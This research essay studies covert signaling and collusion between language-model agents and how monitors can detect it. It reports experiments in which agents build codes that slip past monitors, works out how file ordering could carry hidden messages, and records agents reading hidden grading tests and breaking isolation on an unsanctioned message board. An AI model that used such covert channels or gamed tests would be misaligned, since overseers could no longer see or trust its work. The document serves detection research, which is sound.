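The Hanabi agents developed their codes through long practice with each other. Language models can already read and write before they meet a partner, so they can also use a code because someone asks them to, or improvise one during a task with no change to their weights. Signaling on instruction shows only that an agent is able to signal, while improvised signaling shows that a task's incentives can be enough to produce it. Signals that emerge from joint training on a shared reward would match the theory most closely, but there is the least evidence for them.

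The experiments also study different behavior from that in the sales pipeline. Nearly all of them examine what agents write in a message channel, and none tests for signals in files or tool calls. The closest cases are a choice among equally good summaries and a hint in Hanabi.

### Codes that researchers asked for

*When Numbers Start Talking* (Buscemi, Proverbio and colleagues, January 2026) tested whether bare numbers could work as a code. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, played both sides of four games in which each player chooses whether to cooperate. In Harmony, a player always does better by cooperating, and in the Prisoner's Dilemma, by not cooperating. In Stag Hunt, cooperating is better only if the other player cooperates too. In Snowdrift, each player would like the other to do the work. The researchers gave each agent a cooperative or selfish personality, which its partner didn't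 know. They ran every combination 50 times as a single round and 20 times as a ten-round game.

Some agents could write to each other in English, and some could not communicate. Others were told to send a message of exactly ten numbers, with no meaning assigned to them. In one baseline, agents wrote ten random numbers with no mention of communication, and in the other, a computer program inserted random numbers. The table gives the entropy of the decimal numbers as a share of the maximum, first for one round and then for ten.

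| Game | Sent as a message | Written with no purpose | Inserted by a program |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmony | 0.45, 0.21 | 0.96, 0.95 | 0.98, 0.99 |
| Snowdrift | 0.54, 0.62 | 0.96, 0.95 | 0.98, 0.99 |
| Stag Hunt | 0.50, 0.48 | 0.96, 0.95 | 0.98, 0.99 |
| Prisoner's Dilemma | 0.39, 0.43 | 0.96, 0.95 | 0.98, 0.99 |

The messages were far less random than either baseline. Hexadecimal messages showed the same pattern more weakly, with values between 0.79 and 0.93. The instruction clearly changed what the agents wrote, but low entropy doesn't show whether their partners learned anything from it. In ten-round Harmony, 83 percent of the numbers were 5, the reward for mutual cooperation, and an agent that sends 5 regardless of what it knows gives its partner no information.

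The effects on cooperation varied by game. In single-round Snowdrift, no form of communication made a visible difference, and in Harmony the effect was slight. In single-round Stag Hunt and Prisoner's Dilemma, pairs with one cooperative and one selfish agent cooperated less when they sent decimal messages or wrote in English. In ten-round Snowdrift, cooperation differed between conditions but was low with decimal messages, English and silence.

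In October 2026, Buscemi, Proverbio and colleagues published a larger study, also titled *When Numbers Start Talking*, with 26,880 games and three more models. It also changed the Snowdrift payoffs. Read as rewards, the January payoffs made the game a Prisoner's Dilemma, because a player always did better by leaving the work to the other. With the new payoffs, a player does better to work if the other won't. GPT-4o still showed no effect of communication in a single round, and cooperation over ten rounds now varied little between conditions.

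The October study also tested whether the receiver's choice depended on the most common number in the message it saw. The researchers ran this test separately for each combination of model, game, personalities and number format. About one test in twenty would find a link by chance alone.

| Numbers the receiver saw | Tests that found a link, single round | Tests that found a link, ten rounds |
|---|---|---|
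| Sent as a message | 21 of 60 | 29 of 69 |
| Written with no purpose | 23 of 57 | 12 of 63 |
| Inserted by a program | 0 of 53 | 3 of 61 |

Receivers therefore responded to numbers that another agent had written. But in a single round, they responded to numbers written for no purpose as often as to messages, so the instruction to communicate made no difference. It mattered only over ten rounds, when agents could build on earlier exchanges. A response also doesn't show that the agents shared a meaning. In 18 single-round Stag Hunt games, GPT-4o agents exchanged the same messages, but the cooperative agent cooperated in nine games and defected in nine.

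The effect of messages on cooperation depended on the model. In mixed Stag Hunt pairs, GPT-4o agents cooperated 35 percent of the time with decimal messages and 52 percent with no communication. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, selfish pairs of Claude Haiku 4.5 agents cooperated 53 percent of the time with decimal messages and 2 percent with English messages. For cooperative pairs of Mistral Large agents in the same game, random numbers from a program lowered cooperation to 59 percent, from 95 percent in the other conditions. Since meaningless numbers can also change behavior, a change in behavior is poor evidence of a code.

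Buscemi and colleagues say they studied instructed signaling and did not establish a shared code. Their games also gave the agents little reason to develop one. The agents had separate payoffs, so they weren't a team, and their only private information was their own personalities and intentions.

*Investigating the Development of Task-Oriented Communication in Vision-Language Models* (Carmeli, Paradise and colleagues, 2026) tested pairs of agents built on models that take images as well as text. Both agents saw the same ten images in different orders. The sender described one of them, and the receiver had to pick it out. In some games, the researchers told the sender to invent a concise language. When the images were flags, GPT-4o pairs using such a language picked the right one 89 percent of the time with descriptions of about ten characters, compared with 79 percent in ordinary English.

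In other games, the sender had instructions to invent a language that an outside observer couldn't follow. A GPT-4o receiver with the sender's codebook picked the right flag 98 percent of the time. A GPT-4o overseer that read the same descriptions as plain language was right 53 percent of the time, and 15 human participants averaged 31 percent. Guessing would give 10 percent, so outsiders could still get a good deal of information from a language designed for secrecy.

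### Codes that agents improvised

Carmeli and colleagues' main protocols all relied on instructions, but in one small result GPT-4o invented words without being asked. When senders could use only one word, it made up a new one in 46 percent of its descriptions of flags. It stopped when the limit was raised to two words. A smaller model, Pixtral, invented words in 75 percent of its descriptions, but its partner did no better than guessing.

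*GlossoGen* (Stengel-Eskin, Sander and colleagues, 2026) found that whole languages emerged under similar pressure. One agent could see and treat a sick fictional alien, and its partner had the treatment instructions. Each character they sent used one second of the available time. Each run lasted 15 rounds, with a limit of either 2,000 or 150 characters per round. In half of the runs, the agents could discuss earlier rounds without counting toward the limit.

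With the tight limit and free discussion, pairs of GPT 5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 or Claude Opus 4.7 agents often moved to terse languages that people couldn't understand. The messages' average perplexity, a measure of how poorly a model of English predicted them, was about 320 with the loose limit and no discussion, and 1,700 with the tight limit and discussion. Two weaker models, Qwen3-32B and Llama-3.3-70B, didn't develop languages of their own. They could still learn an existing one by watching other agents use it, without seeing the discussions that had defined it.

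These agents used an explicit channel and changed their language because the channel was expensive. They also agreed on the code in a discussion that a monitor could read. Someone who saw only the task messages would not understand them, but the agents had no reason to hide anything.

*Despite Instructions* (Dineen, Ren and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which the agents could not discuss anything with each other. In each round, a sender saw one of four secret values and chose one of four summaries of the same public report. The summaries were equally accurate, and none mentioned the value. A receiver saw the chosen summary and guessed the value, then both agents learned whether the guess was right. They had no agreed code and no examples of one, and their weights stayed fixed. The sender was told to maximize the team's score and to keep the value confidential. After 24 rounds,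 pairs of agents running OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol guessed the value correctly 95 percent of the time, compared with 25 percent by chance.

Of all the studies of language models, this one is the most similar to the example of the cleaned file. The study met all five conditions for a signaling incentive. The sender had to pick one of four summaries, all of which did the job equally well. The sender also had private information that the receiver could use, the receiver could see which summary was picked, and the instructions ruled out sharing the information openly. But the summary was itself a message, so the result doesn't show that agents would also signal through files or tool calls.

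Such a code is not hard to find for an agent that looks for one, because there are only 24 ways to match four summaries with four values. Dineen and colleagues calculate that if the sender stuck to one matching, a receiver that simply tried values and remembered what worked would average 71 percent after eight rounds and 99 percent after 24. In a separate set of 20 games, Sol pairs had reached only 54 percent after eight rounds. Their speed is therefore less striking than the fact that they converged at all, since the sender was instructed not to disclose the value.

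The control tests show that the pairs relied on feedback and on both agents' memory of earlier rounds. The researchers continued those 20 games from the eighth round with and without further feedback. Accuracy rose to 87.5 percent with feedback and stayed near 58 percent without it. In another test, they erased one agent's memory of earlier rounds throughout the game. Accuracy fell to chance when the receiver lost its memory and to 39 percent when the sender did.

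Only six of the nine pairings the researchers report did better than chance. Sol could learn to read Claude Sonnet 5's choices, but when the two swapped roles, Sonnet made the same guess in every final test.

In a second experiment, the sender wrote its own updates on a simulated security incident, and a monitor blocked any that seemed to disclose the confidential finding or contain a code. Sol was both receiver and monitor in every game, and each sender played ten games of 60 rounds. A blocked update counted as a failure, so scores could fall below the 25 percent expected from guessing.

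| Sender | Final updates the monitor let through | Finding recovered |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 100% | 98.8% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 100% | 96.2% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 80% | 36.9% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 94% | 21.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 10% | 3.8% |

Opus established a channel in three of its ten games, so its average combines games with a channel and games without one. Luna's updates usually passed the monitor but gave the receiver no information, while the monitor rejected nearly all of Sonnet's final updates. Dineen and colleagues suggest that some models may have crossed a capability threshold. The results are consistent with that idea but don't establish it, because the models may also differ in how they weigh the confidentiality instruction.

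The two experiments involve different kinds of covertness. The first had no monitor, but the sender couldn't state the value openly because its menu contained only accurate summaries of the public report. In the second, the team lost a point when the monitor recognized a signal and blocked the update, so it had a reason to prefer signals the monitor would miss. The scores alone can't show whether a sender chose its wording to get past the monitor or because its instructions left nothing else to vary.

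Rewording the messages only partly blocked the signaling. When a separate Sol agent rewrote the final updates from the ten Sol games, recovery fell from 98.8 to 45 percent. But in three new games where the rewriting began in the first round, the agents learned to signal despite it, and recovery ended between 75 and 87.5 percent.

Agents have also found ways to communicate outside such experiments. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents that OpenAI meant to keep isolated had communicated on an unsanctioned message board in July 2026. The incident shows that these agents sought to communicate, but they improvised an explicit channel rather than signaling through their task actions.

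### Codes that models already share

Agents that work out a code separately have to choose the same one when several would work equally well. Two copies of one language model might do so by default, since they have the same training.

Carmeli and colleagues tested this by withholding the sender's secret codebook and asking the receiver to invent its own from the same images. GPT-4o receivers correctly interpreted messages from GPT-4o senders 71 percent of the time with flags, 60 percent with photographs and 56 percent with geometric scenes. A receiver based on another model, Qwen2-VL, scored 43, 15 and 20 percent with the same senders. The GPT-4o overseer, which read the messages as plain language, scored 53, 48 and 25 percent. Most of the GPT-4o receivers' success with photographs therefore didn't depend on a secret code. Their advantage over the overseer was much larger with geometric scenes,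 where reading the messages as plain language worked badly.

Dineen and colleagues asked new Sol senders and receivers, separately, to match four values with four messages. For some sets of messages, the two roles favored the same matching before they had exchanged anything. With one set, a receiver whose sender used the favored matching was right every time from the start. When the sender used a conflicting matching, the receiver got every value wrong at first, though feedback had corrected this by the eighth round. With another set, agents agreed completely when asked separately, but receivers were right only 59 percent of the time when play began. Shared expectations can therefore give a team a code before any learning, but asking agents separately isn't a reliable way to predict when this will happen.

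Models may also take a code from human writing and wrongly assume that their partner uses it. In one of Hayler and colleagues' games, Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.2 played a small version of Hanabi in which one mistake ended the game. Gemini gave a hint about 1s to point out a red 1 that GPT could play. The hint also marked an older yellow 1, which was useless because the team had already played a yellow 1. Many human players follow a convention of never hinting at useless cards. GPT assumed that Gemini did too, played the older card and lost the game. Because a hint is a move as well as a message, this is a rare example of a language model looking for extra meaning in a partner's move. However, it is a single episode, and Gemini hadn't intended the meaning that GPT found.

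### Codes produced by training

Training can produce codes that people can't read when designers build a channel between agents. *Hidden Messages Between Diffusion Language Model Agents* (2026) describes agents that write by gradually filling in a blank draft. At set points, each agent converts part of its internal state into a block of 512 numbers and receives the average of the blocks sent to it. No agent sees another's text. A monitor would find the numbers hard to interpret, but the designers know where the channel is.

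Training can also lead a single model to disguise what it writes. *Large language models can learn and generalize steganographic chain-of-thought under process supervision* (2025) reports that models did this when training rewarded correct answers and penalized certain strings in their written reasoning.

For groups of agents, Dineen and colleagues cite a 2025 study in which Mathew and colleagues elicited collusion through hidden messages in text. Mathew's team did this both by training the models' weights and by having other models rewrite the agents' instructions. Stengel-Eskin and colleagues attribute the behavior to misspecified rewards. The researchers were looking for codes, and they rewarded the agents for more than an ordinary shared task.

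Other researchers train teams of language models on a shared reward. According to *The Landscape of Agentic Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (2025), they typically treat the team as several agents that each see part of a changing situation, the kind of problem that Bernstein and colleagues studied. *History Matters* (2026) describes one training method, MAGRPO, which fine-tunes several models together on multi-turn writing and coding tasks, using feedback about the group's work. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces* (2026) notes that MAGRPO gives every agent the same team reward and doesn't directly address free-riding. Codes emerged in Hanabi under much the same conditions, with a shared reward and each agent seeing only part of the situation.

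The main findings from such teams concern performance. *Stronger-MAS* (2025) reports that joint training raised accuracy on planning tasks from 14–47 percent to 96–99.5 percent, with smaller gains in coding and mathematics. Joint training also made the agents specialize more in their roles. Qiu, Xu and Yue (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning-Augmented LLM Agents for Collaborative Decision Making and Performance Optimization*, trained a team on a joint reward for quality and speed, minus a penalty for coordination. The team worked three times as fast as a single agent, and its code passed 74.6 percent of tests. If the penalty covers messages, it gives the agents a reason to convey information through actions that aren't penalized.

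Neither set of findings comes from a search for codes, so neither shows that the teams had none. Scores could rise and roles could sharpen because each agent does its own part better, or because the agents have learned to read one another's habits. A substitution test can distinguish these explanations. Dineen and colleagues took updates that Sol senders had written for one finding and gave them to receivers in rounds where the true finding was different. In all 160 decisions they tested, the receiver followed the substituted update. To run the same test on a jointly trained team, researchers would replace one agent's file or tool call with an equally good one that the agent had produced when it knew something else, then check whether its partner acted differently.

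## Does an orchestrated pipeline give its subagents a reason to signal?

Whether a pipeline gives its subagents a reason to signal depends on what information each stage receives, how much it can pass on, and whether the agents actually share a goal.

### The pipeline as a network of decisions

*On the Reliability Limits of LLM-Based Multi-Agent Planning* (Ao, Gao and Simchi-Levi, 2026) models a pipeline as a graph without loops. Each point in the graph is a stage, and earlier stages send messages of limited size to later ones. The last stage must make a decision about an unknown fact Y, such as the right answer to a question. The pipeline has two kinds of evidence. The common signal B is the shared material, such as the user's prompt and the retrieved documents. A private signal is new evidence that enters at one stage, such as the result of a database lookup.

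Let E be all this evidence, and let V(E) be the lowest expected loss a single ideal decision maker could achieve with it. Ao and colleagues prove that no network of stages can do better than V(E). The stages can select, rephrase and combine the evidence, but none of this adds information about Y.

A real model doesn't use its evidence perfectly, so a pipeline can still beat a single agent. In *WideSeek-R1*, Xu, Xu and colleagues (2026) tested a small model on filling in large tables by searching. It scored 20.1 percent alone and 31.2 percent when it could delegate to copies of itself, though the copies may also have gathered more evidence.

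Now let M be everything that reaches the last stage. If that stage reports probabilities for Y and the team scores them by logarithmic loss, the cost of passing the evidence through the pipeline is exactly

V(M) − V(E) = I(Y; E | M).

The right side is a conditional mutual information, which measures how much the full evidence would still reveal about Y to someone who already has M. Suppose that one of 50 documents is fabricated, each is equally likely to be the fabrication, and an earlier agent has found it. If M doesn't mention it, the gap is log₂ 50, or 5.6 bits. If M places it among the 25 newest documents, the gap is 4.6 bits, and if M identifies it, the gap is zero. In a chain of stages, the losses at each handoff add up.

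Ao and colleagues study reliability, so treating their gap as a reason to signal is an inference. Suppose M contains only the official messages, and S is what the last agent could learn from how an earlier agent arranged its files. Adding S reduces the loss by I(Y; S | M), which can't be larger than the original gap. The gap therefore limits how much signaling could help. Whether signaling is worthwhile also depends on whether the last agent sees the files, whether the earlier agent can freely vary them, and whether a plain sentence would work as well.

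For pipelines without private signals, Ao and colleagues prove that designing the best network is equivalent to choosing the best compressed version of B for the last stage. They note that this simplification fails when agents have private signals, and cite Witsenhausen's counterexample as proof that the best rules may then have agents signal through their actions. Even without private signals in their sense, one agent can know more than another, because B is "common" only in that no stage adds evidence of its own, and the last stage may see just a summary of it.

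### A large gap without a narrow channel

Ao and colleagues also tested relays of agents on 200 four-option questions from a general knowledge test. Only the first agent saw the question, and each later agent saw only the previous one's output. These are the results for GPT-4.1 mini, an OpenAI model from 2025.

| Set-up | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| One agent | 90.7% |
| Two agents, passing prose | 41.2% |
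| Three agents, passing prose | 43.5% |
| Five agents, passing prose | 22.5% |
| Guessing | 25% |

With another model, o4-mini, accuracy fell from 89.9 percent for one agent to 37.0 percent for three. The format of the messages also affected accuracy. On a subset of 50 questions, three agents answered 58.1 percent correctly when they passed prose and 75.2 percent when they passed a probability for each option.

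These losses are large, but they don't show that the agents needed a hidden code. In the three-agent relay, the first agent had instructions to analyze the question in two or three paragraphs without answering it. That is usually enough room to copy out a multiple-choice question. The relay lost information because of what the agents wrote, and a better message would have fixed this without signaling.

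In a separate test with questions about 200 fictional entities, a single agent's accuracy rose from 24.3 to 82.7 percent when it could look the entities up. If only one subagent in a pipeline had the lookup tool, it would hold private information that the others badly needed.

### A researcher and a writer

Suppose a researcher subagent reads 50 documents and sends a writer subagent a summary of up to 200 words. It also leaves a file of notes on each document, and the writer opens all of these files. The researcher has noticed that document 31 is fabricated. The table applies the five conditions for a signaling incentive to this example.

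| Condition | The writer has only the summary and notes | The writer also reads all 50 documents |
|---|---|---|
| The sender has private information | Holds | Fails if the writer also spots the fabrication |
| The receiver could use it | Holds, because the writer would drop claims based on document 31 | Holds |
| The receiver observes some effect of the sender's action | Holds, because the writer opens the files | Holds |
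| The sender has slack | Holds if the files can be in any order | Holds |
| No explicit channel does the job as well for the same cost or less | Depends on how full the summary is | No longer matters |

Fifty files can be arranged in about 3 × 10⁶⁴ orders, so their order can encode 214 bits. That is more than enough to identify one document, which takes fewer than 6 bits, or to mark every document as sound or doubtful, which takes 50.

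The fifth condition is the hardest to meet. Two hundred words are more than enough to say that document 31 is a fabrication, so the question is what the warning would displace. Let the warning be worth w to the team and the displaced words v. Let c be the cost of arranging the files, and e the probability that the writer misses the code. The plain warning gains the team w − v, and the code gains it (1 − e)w − c. The code is better only if

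c + ew < v.

If w is 10, e is 0.1 and arranging the files takes no effort, the left side is 1. In a summary with room to spare, v is close to zero, so the plain warning is better. If the summary is so full that the warning would displace words worth 2, the code is better, with a net value of 9 compared with 8 for the plain warning.

The researcher could also write the warning in plain words in its notes on document 31. A monitor that read only the summary would miss it, but anyone who opened the file would understand it. The researcher has a reason to signal through file order only when something, such as a fixed format or a filter, rules out plain words in both the summary and the notes.

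Even if the writer can access the documents, the researcher's knowledge remains useful private information until the writer has read them. If the writer knows that there is one fabrication and can recognize it on sight, it still has to read about 25 documents on average to find it. A signal from the researcher saves that effort.

### What training lets agents learn

Pipelines differ in whether training can change the sender of a code, the receiver, both or neither.

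Some developers train all the agents together. *Multi-Agent Deep Research* (2025) trains a main agent and the sub-agent it calls, each with its own objective. In Xu and colleagues' WideSeek-R1, the lead agent and subagents are copies of one model, trained together with a reward based mainly on the final answer. For each question, the method compares a group of attempts and reinforces those that did better than average. If two of eight attempts earn a reward of 1 and the rest earn 0, the successes score +1.73 and the failures −0.58. Every agent and every token in an attempt gets the same score.

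Such training could teach the agents a code, as self-play did in Hanabi. For example, subagents might learn to list doubtful findings last, and the lead agent might learn to discount them. But the same score reinforces everything else the agents wrote. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces* warns that spreading one reward over a long run leaves only a weak training signal for each part. Only two of the 84 works in its collection assign a training signal to individual messages.

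*From Delegation to Coordination* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes a more selective method, developed mainly at the Chinese company Ant Group. The agents also share one model, and the team's reward depends only on whether the final answer is correct. During training, a judge labels each subagent's report helpful, neutral or harmful, based on the correct answer, the assignment and the evidence the subagent found. Subagents aren't penalized for helpful reports when the team fails, or rewarded for harmful ones when the team succeeds. On a difficult web-search test, this raised accuracy by 2.49 percentage points over giving every agent the same credit.

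The judge would discourage some codes but not others. In Nayyar and Teneketzis's detection problem, the best code had an observer announce "0" to mean that it didn't know. A judge that found such a statement misleading would deny it credit. If the code lay only in the order of accurate findings, the judge would still give credit, because it assesses evidence and usefulness. Wu and colleagues also penalize the model for drifting far from its original behavior, which discourages strange wording.

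Other developers train only the orchestrator. *Kimi K2.5* (2026), a technical report from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, describes subagents that run on fixed earlier versions of the model. Moonshot treats their outputs as observations from the orchestrator's environment. It chose this design because a correct final answer doesn't prove that every subagent did well, and because training the orchestrator and subagents together can be unstable. Kimi's *K2.6 Agent Swarm [Beta]*, a help page for the next version, describes the same arrangement.

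An orchestrator trained with frozen subagents can learn to read habits they already have. If they tend to write shorter reports when they are unsure, it can learn to trust short reports less. The subagents aren't signaling, since they would write the same way if nobody read their reports. They also can't learn a new code with each other through training. The orchestrator could still learn to put a code in its instructions, for example by telling a subagent to list doubtful sources last, but a monitor could read it there.

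A third kind of pipeline combines fixed models through prompts and ordinary software. *ArcticSwarm* (2026) describes a research system whose software gives each subagent a new role, prompt and set of tools with every assignment. The same subagent can therefore browse the web and later review others' work. *Agent Team Work Zone* (2026) describes teams of Claude Code agents that leave each other messages in files labeled with the sender, recipient and status.

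If the subagents' weights are fixed, a code has to come from their instructions, habits they already share, or experience within the task. The GPT-5.6 Sol pairs that worked out a code in 24 rounds needed feedback after each round on whether they had succeeded. A pipeline that gets one verdict at the end gives its subagents far less to learn from. Stored files could preserve a convention between sessions if agents kept reading them.

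As of May 2026, public material on two widely used products, OpenAI's Codex and Anthropic's Claude Code, did not disclose whether their developers train the agents to coordinate, according to the survey of orchestration traces.

### How real teams use messages and files

In *When Agents Coordinate*, Destefanis and Aste (2026) recorded 1,902 runs of coding agents, nearly all of them in teams. All the agents used the same fixed model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, and could send each other free-form messages. In one task, each agent held part of a specification and the team had to reconstruct the whole. In the other, agents were responsible for successive steps of a calculation. The researchers logged every message and every use of the file tools. The table gives averages per run for the specification task when agents could use files freely.

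| Agents | Messages | File writes | File reads |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 6.1 | 3.0 | 2.5 |
| 4 | 28.5 | 4.5 | 3.3 |
| 8 | 71.3 | 6.9 | 38.8, of which about 15 in the team's own workspace |

When eight-agent teams on this task had to coordinate through files, they produced about 42 percent fewer output tokens, because many agents can read the same file. On the step-by-step task, the same rule increased output by about 10 percent. Those agents already passed their work along in files, and tended to write files before sending messages even though they were prompted to coordinate by message. A monitor that read only messages would therefore miss much of their communication, though nothing suggests that the agents wanted to hide it.

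The logs show which agents sent messages and which opened files, but the researchers did not record the messages' contents in these measurements or test whether an agent's choice of file name or order gave its partners information. The study therefore can't confirm or rule out a code. It does show that the third condition often holds, since agents regularly open each other's files.

It also gives two reasons to doubt that these teams needed one: the agents could write to each other freely, and they often looked for their partners' private information directly. They opened another agent's private prompt in 129 runs, and an agent that can read its partner's instructions has less need to infer them from signals. Destefanis and Aste later repeated part of the experiment with dummy files in place of the real prompts, and agents opened a dummy prompt in 66 percent of 244 runs.

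Real agents can fall short of the best joint policy even when one clear message over an open channel would be enough to reach it. In an eight-step invoice calculation, teams of two or four agents succeeded in nine runs out of ten. With eight agents, one per step, all ten runs failed for the same reason. One agent had instructions to pass the tax on unrounded, and the next had instructions to round everything once at the end. The agents discussed rounding in every run but never settled how to do it.

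### If the agents want different things

In the same experiments, agents searched for the hidden tests that would grade their work, although no prompt asked them to. They opened the tests in 234 of the main runs and opened a dummy version in 80 percent of the repeated runs. Agents trying to pass the tests may share a goal with each other that only partly matches the user's.

In *Multi-Agent Systems Should be Treated as Principal-Agent Problems*, Rauba, Cepenas and van der Schaar (2026) argue that developers should expect such differences. In economics, a principal delegates work to an agent that knows things the principal doesn't and may have different aims. The agent may hide what it knows or what kind of agent it is, which economists call adverse selection. It may also take actions the principal can't see, which they call moral hazard. Rauba and colleagues treat the orchestrator as the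 principal and the subagents as its agents. Subagents have their own context and reasoning, and the orchestrator would lose much of the benefit of delegating if it checked everything.

In the team model, the researcher and writer can agree completely and still lose something because the summary is short, and that loss makes a code useful. Rauba and colleagues therefore go too far in saying that private information causes no problem by itself if the agents' incentives agree, on the grounds that such agents report truthfully.

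The two models make different predictions about the researcher.

| Situation | The researcher shares the team's goal | The researcher has a conflicting goal |
|---|---|---|
| The summary is too short for everything | It leaves out what helps the report least | It leaves out what would hurt its own aim |
| The summary gets more room | It states the warning plainly, and the code loses its purpose | It may go on withholding the warning |
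| The writer learns to read the file order | The report improves | The researcher may use the order to mislead |
| A monitor watches but imposes no cost | It behaves as before | It may behave better while it believes someone is watching |

The evidence Rauba and colleagues cite for conflicting goals comes largely from simulated conflicts between a model and its human overseers, such as a threat to replace the model. They describe a language model deceiving another model that supervises it as a forward-looking case. Their argument is therefore stronger as a warning about what could happen than as a description of ordinary pipelines.

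Training agents on the final result brings them closer to being a team, but only with respect to what the reward measures. Moonshot gave its orchestrator temporary bonuses for creating subagents and for the subtasks they finished. The second bonus was meant to stop the orchestrator from earning the first by creating many subagents with no useful work to do. An orchestrator that did this would have been rewarded for something its developers didn't want, even with every subagent frozen.

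Both models can apply to the same pipeline. Subagents that share a reward may be a team, while the user or developer is a principal whose goal they only partly share. The subagents would then have a team's reason to inform one another, and might also have a reason to hide this communication from the principal.

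## What can a monitor detect?

Whether an action is a signal depends on what the agent would have done if it had known something else, or if nobody could see the result. No single action reveals this. In the one-bit example, subagent A runs a second pass over a file when a shop's figures are bad, and subagent B reads the timestamp. Running the pass and skipping it are both reasonable, so a monitor that judges actions one at a time would approve either. To find the signal, it has to compare many actions with what A knew and how B responded.

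### What an action log shows

Suppose that the pass carries no penalty (c = 0) and that a random half of the files contain bad figures. A's log shows a pass for about half the files, in no pattern. An agent that flipped a fair coin for each file to decide whether to make the pass would leave the same kind of log, however long the monitor watched.

A monitor that also has a list of the bad files can test whether A's choices are linked to them. Suppose it tests a code fixed in advance, such as "pass means bad". If A's choices are unrelated to which files are bad, each file matches the code with probability 1/2, and ten matches in a row have probability 1/1024. If the monitor also accepts the opposite code, the probability doubles to 1/512. If it checks 100 unrelated yes-or-no features of A's work, the chance that at least one matches either code on all ten files is about 18 percent. With twenty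 files, that chance drops to about 1 in 5,000.

A monitor that checks after every file has many chances to raise a false alarm. *Detecting Multi-Agent Collusion Through Multi-Agent Interpretability* (Rose, Cullen and colleagues, 2026) describes a standard way to allow for this. The monitor starts with a score of 1. After each file, it multiplies the score by the probability of A's choice if A uses the code, divided by the probability if A doesn't. If it raises the alarm when the score reaches 1,000, the chance of ever raising a false alarm is at most 1 in 1,000. If A always follows the code, each match doubles the score, so the tenth match triggers the alarm. If A follows the code 90 percent of the time, the alarm takes roughly 20 files.

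Costly signals also show up as unexplained inefficiency. At c = 0.2, A's signaling adds an average cost of 0.1 per file for passes that don't improve the data. If the cost per file varies for other reasons with a standard deviation of 1, the monitor needs about 400 files before this excess is two standard errors above zero. It also needs to know what the job should cost. Even then, the excess may have an innocent explanation, such as a habit of double-checking files that look odd. An unexplained cost is a reason to look at how B responds. Signals that use choices that don't affect the cost leave no such trace. The entropy of A's choices limits how much information they can convey, but it doesn't show that they convey any.

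### Why a link is not proof

A subagent's actions depend on what it knows even when it is only doing its job well. If subagent A deletes invented rows only to clean the data, it will delete rows in exactly the files that contain invented ones. A monitor that treated every correlation between what a subagent knows and what it does as a signal would flag every competent subagent.

*On the Pitfalls of Measuring Emergent Communication* (2019) distinguishes two requirements for communication, positive signaling and positive listening. In positive signaling, the sender's message is statistically related to what it has observed or is about to do. In positive listening, the receiver changes its beliefs or behavior because of the message. *Learning to Communicate with Strangers via Channel Randomisation Methods* (2021) notes that agents sometimes learn to signal without learning to listen. The survey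 *Emergent Multi-Agent Communication in the Deep Learning Era* (2020) recommends measuring the causal influence of messages on the receiver, because the receiver may ignore even informative messages.

In a pipeline, influence alone isn't enough either, because B is supposed to respond to the file that A cleans. The monitor needs to measure how much of an action's value comes from changing B's beliefs. One way is to hide the action's trace from B and leave its other effects in place. The table compares the second pass with two cases of deleting rows, using made-up payoffs for the deletions.

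| A's policy | Payoff if B sees what A did | Payoff if the trace is hidden | Value through B's beliefs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delete invented rows; B ignores the gap | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0 |
| Delete invented rows; B learns from the gap | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.1 |
| Run a second pass when the figures are bad | 1 − c/2 | 1/2 − c/2 | 1/2 |

The deletion is worth making whether or not B learns from the gap. The second pass is useful only for its effect on B's beliefs, so if the trace were hidden from B, A would have no reason to favor the bad files, even if the pass took no effort.

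A monitor often can't hide the trace from the receiver without disrupting the work. In Witsenhausen's problem, the first controller's signal is the state that the second controller has to correct, and the second controller can't do that if the state is hidden. In such cases, the monitor has to change what the sender knows or does.

### Intervention tests

A monitor can test whether A encodes private information by rerunning it on a file that differs only in whether the shop's figures are sound. If A changes the column order, which has no bearing on the forecast, its private information is affecting a choice that the task leaves free. To test whether B reads the signal, the monitor can reorder the columns and see whether B's forecast changes. Dineen and colleagues ran this kind of substitution test on written updates.

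B might also react to a new column order just because a language model's answers vary, so the test needs a comparison. *Detecting Covert Collusion between AI Agents through Partner-Outsider Positive Listening* (Denamganaï, 2026) compared the intended receiver with an uninvolved copy of the same model. The agents were three sellers and three buyers in a simulated market that ran for ten hours. Sellers could send each other one message an hour. In some markets, two sellers had private instructions containing a code. If the first seller's message began with S, the second was to hold its asking price, and if it began with L, the second was to lower it. A script wrote the first seller's messages, and every remark had an S version and an L version with the same meaning.

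Denamganaï then replayed the second seller's logged prompts with the message reworded, and gave the outsider the same prompts without the private instructions and notes. For each of them, he measured, on a scale from 0 to 1, how much the rewording changed the probabilities of raising, holding, lowering or withdrawing the price. The gap is the second seller's change minus the outsider's. For comparison, Claude Haiku 5.5 read all the sellers' messages in each market and judged whether the sellers were colluding.

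| Market | Gap between partner and outsider | Markets flagged from messages alone |
|---|---|---|
| No collusion | −0.015 | 9 of 10 |
| Shared reward, neutral messages | −0.012 | 10 of 10 |
| Shared reward, openly stated intention | −0.100 | 10 of 10 |
| Code | 0.590 | 6 of 10 |
| Code, and a stated intention that agrees with it | 0.480 | 9 of 10 |
| Code, and a stated intention that contradicts it | 0.525 | The same ten markets |

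The gap was large whenever there was a code and close to zero otherwise. The outsider also responded when the first seller stated its intention openly, so the small gaps don't mean that it ignored the messages. The message reader flagged the market with no collusion more often than the one with only a code, because the unscripted sellers had talked openly about price floors. An overseer might well want to know about such talk. When the message reader saw only the first seller's messages, it found no collusion in any of the 50 markets.

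Denamganaï tested only messages, not files or other actions, and supplied a code that rewording would destroy. Because the messages were scripted, the test doesn't show whether a model would invent such a code, and the sellers didn't adapt to the test. The test also can't detect a code in the choice of what to say, because a faithful rewording preserves the meaning. If two agents share a code because they are copies of one model, an outsider with the same weights may read it too, which would shrink the gap between what the outsider and the agents can read.

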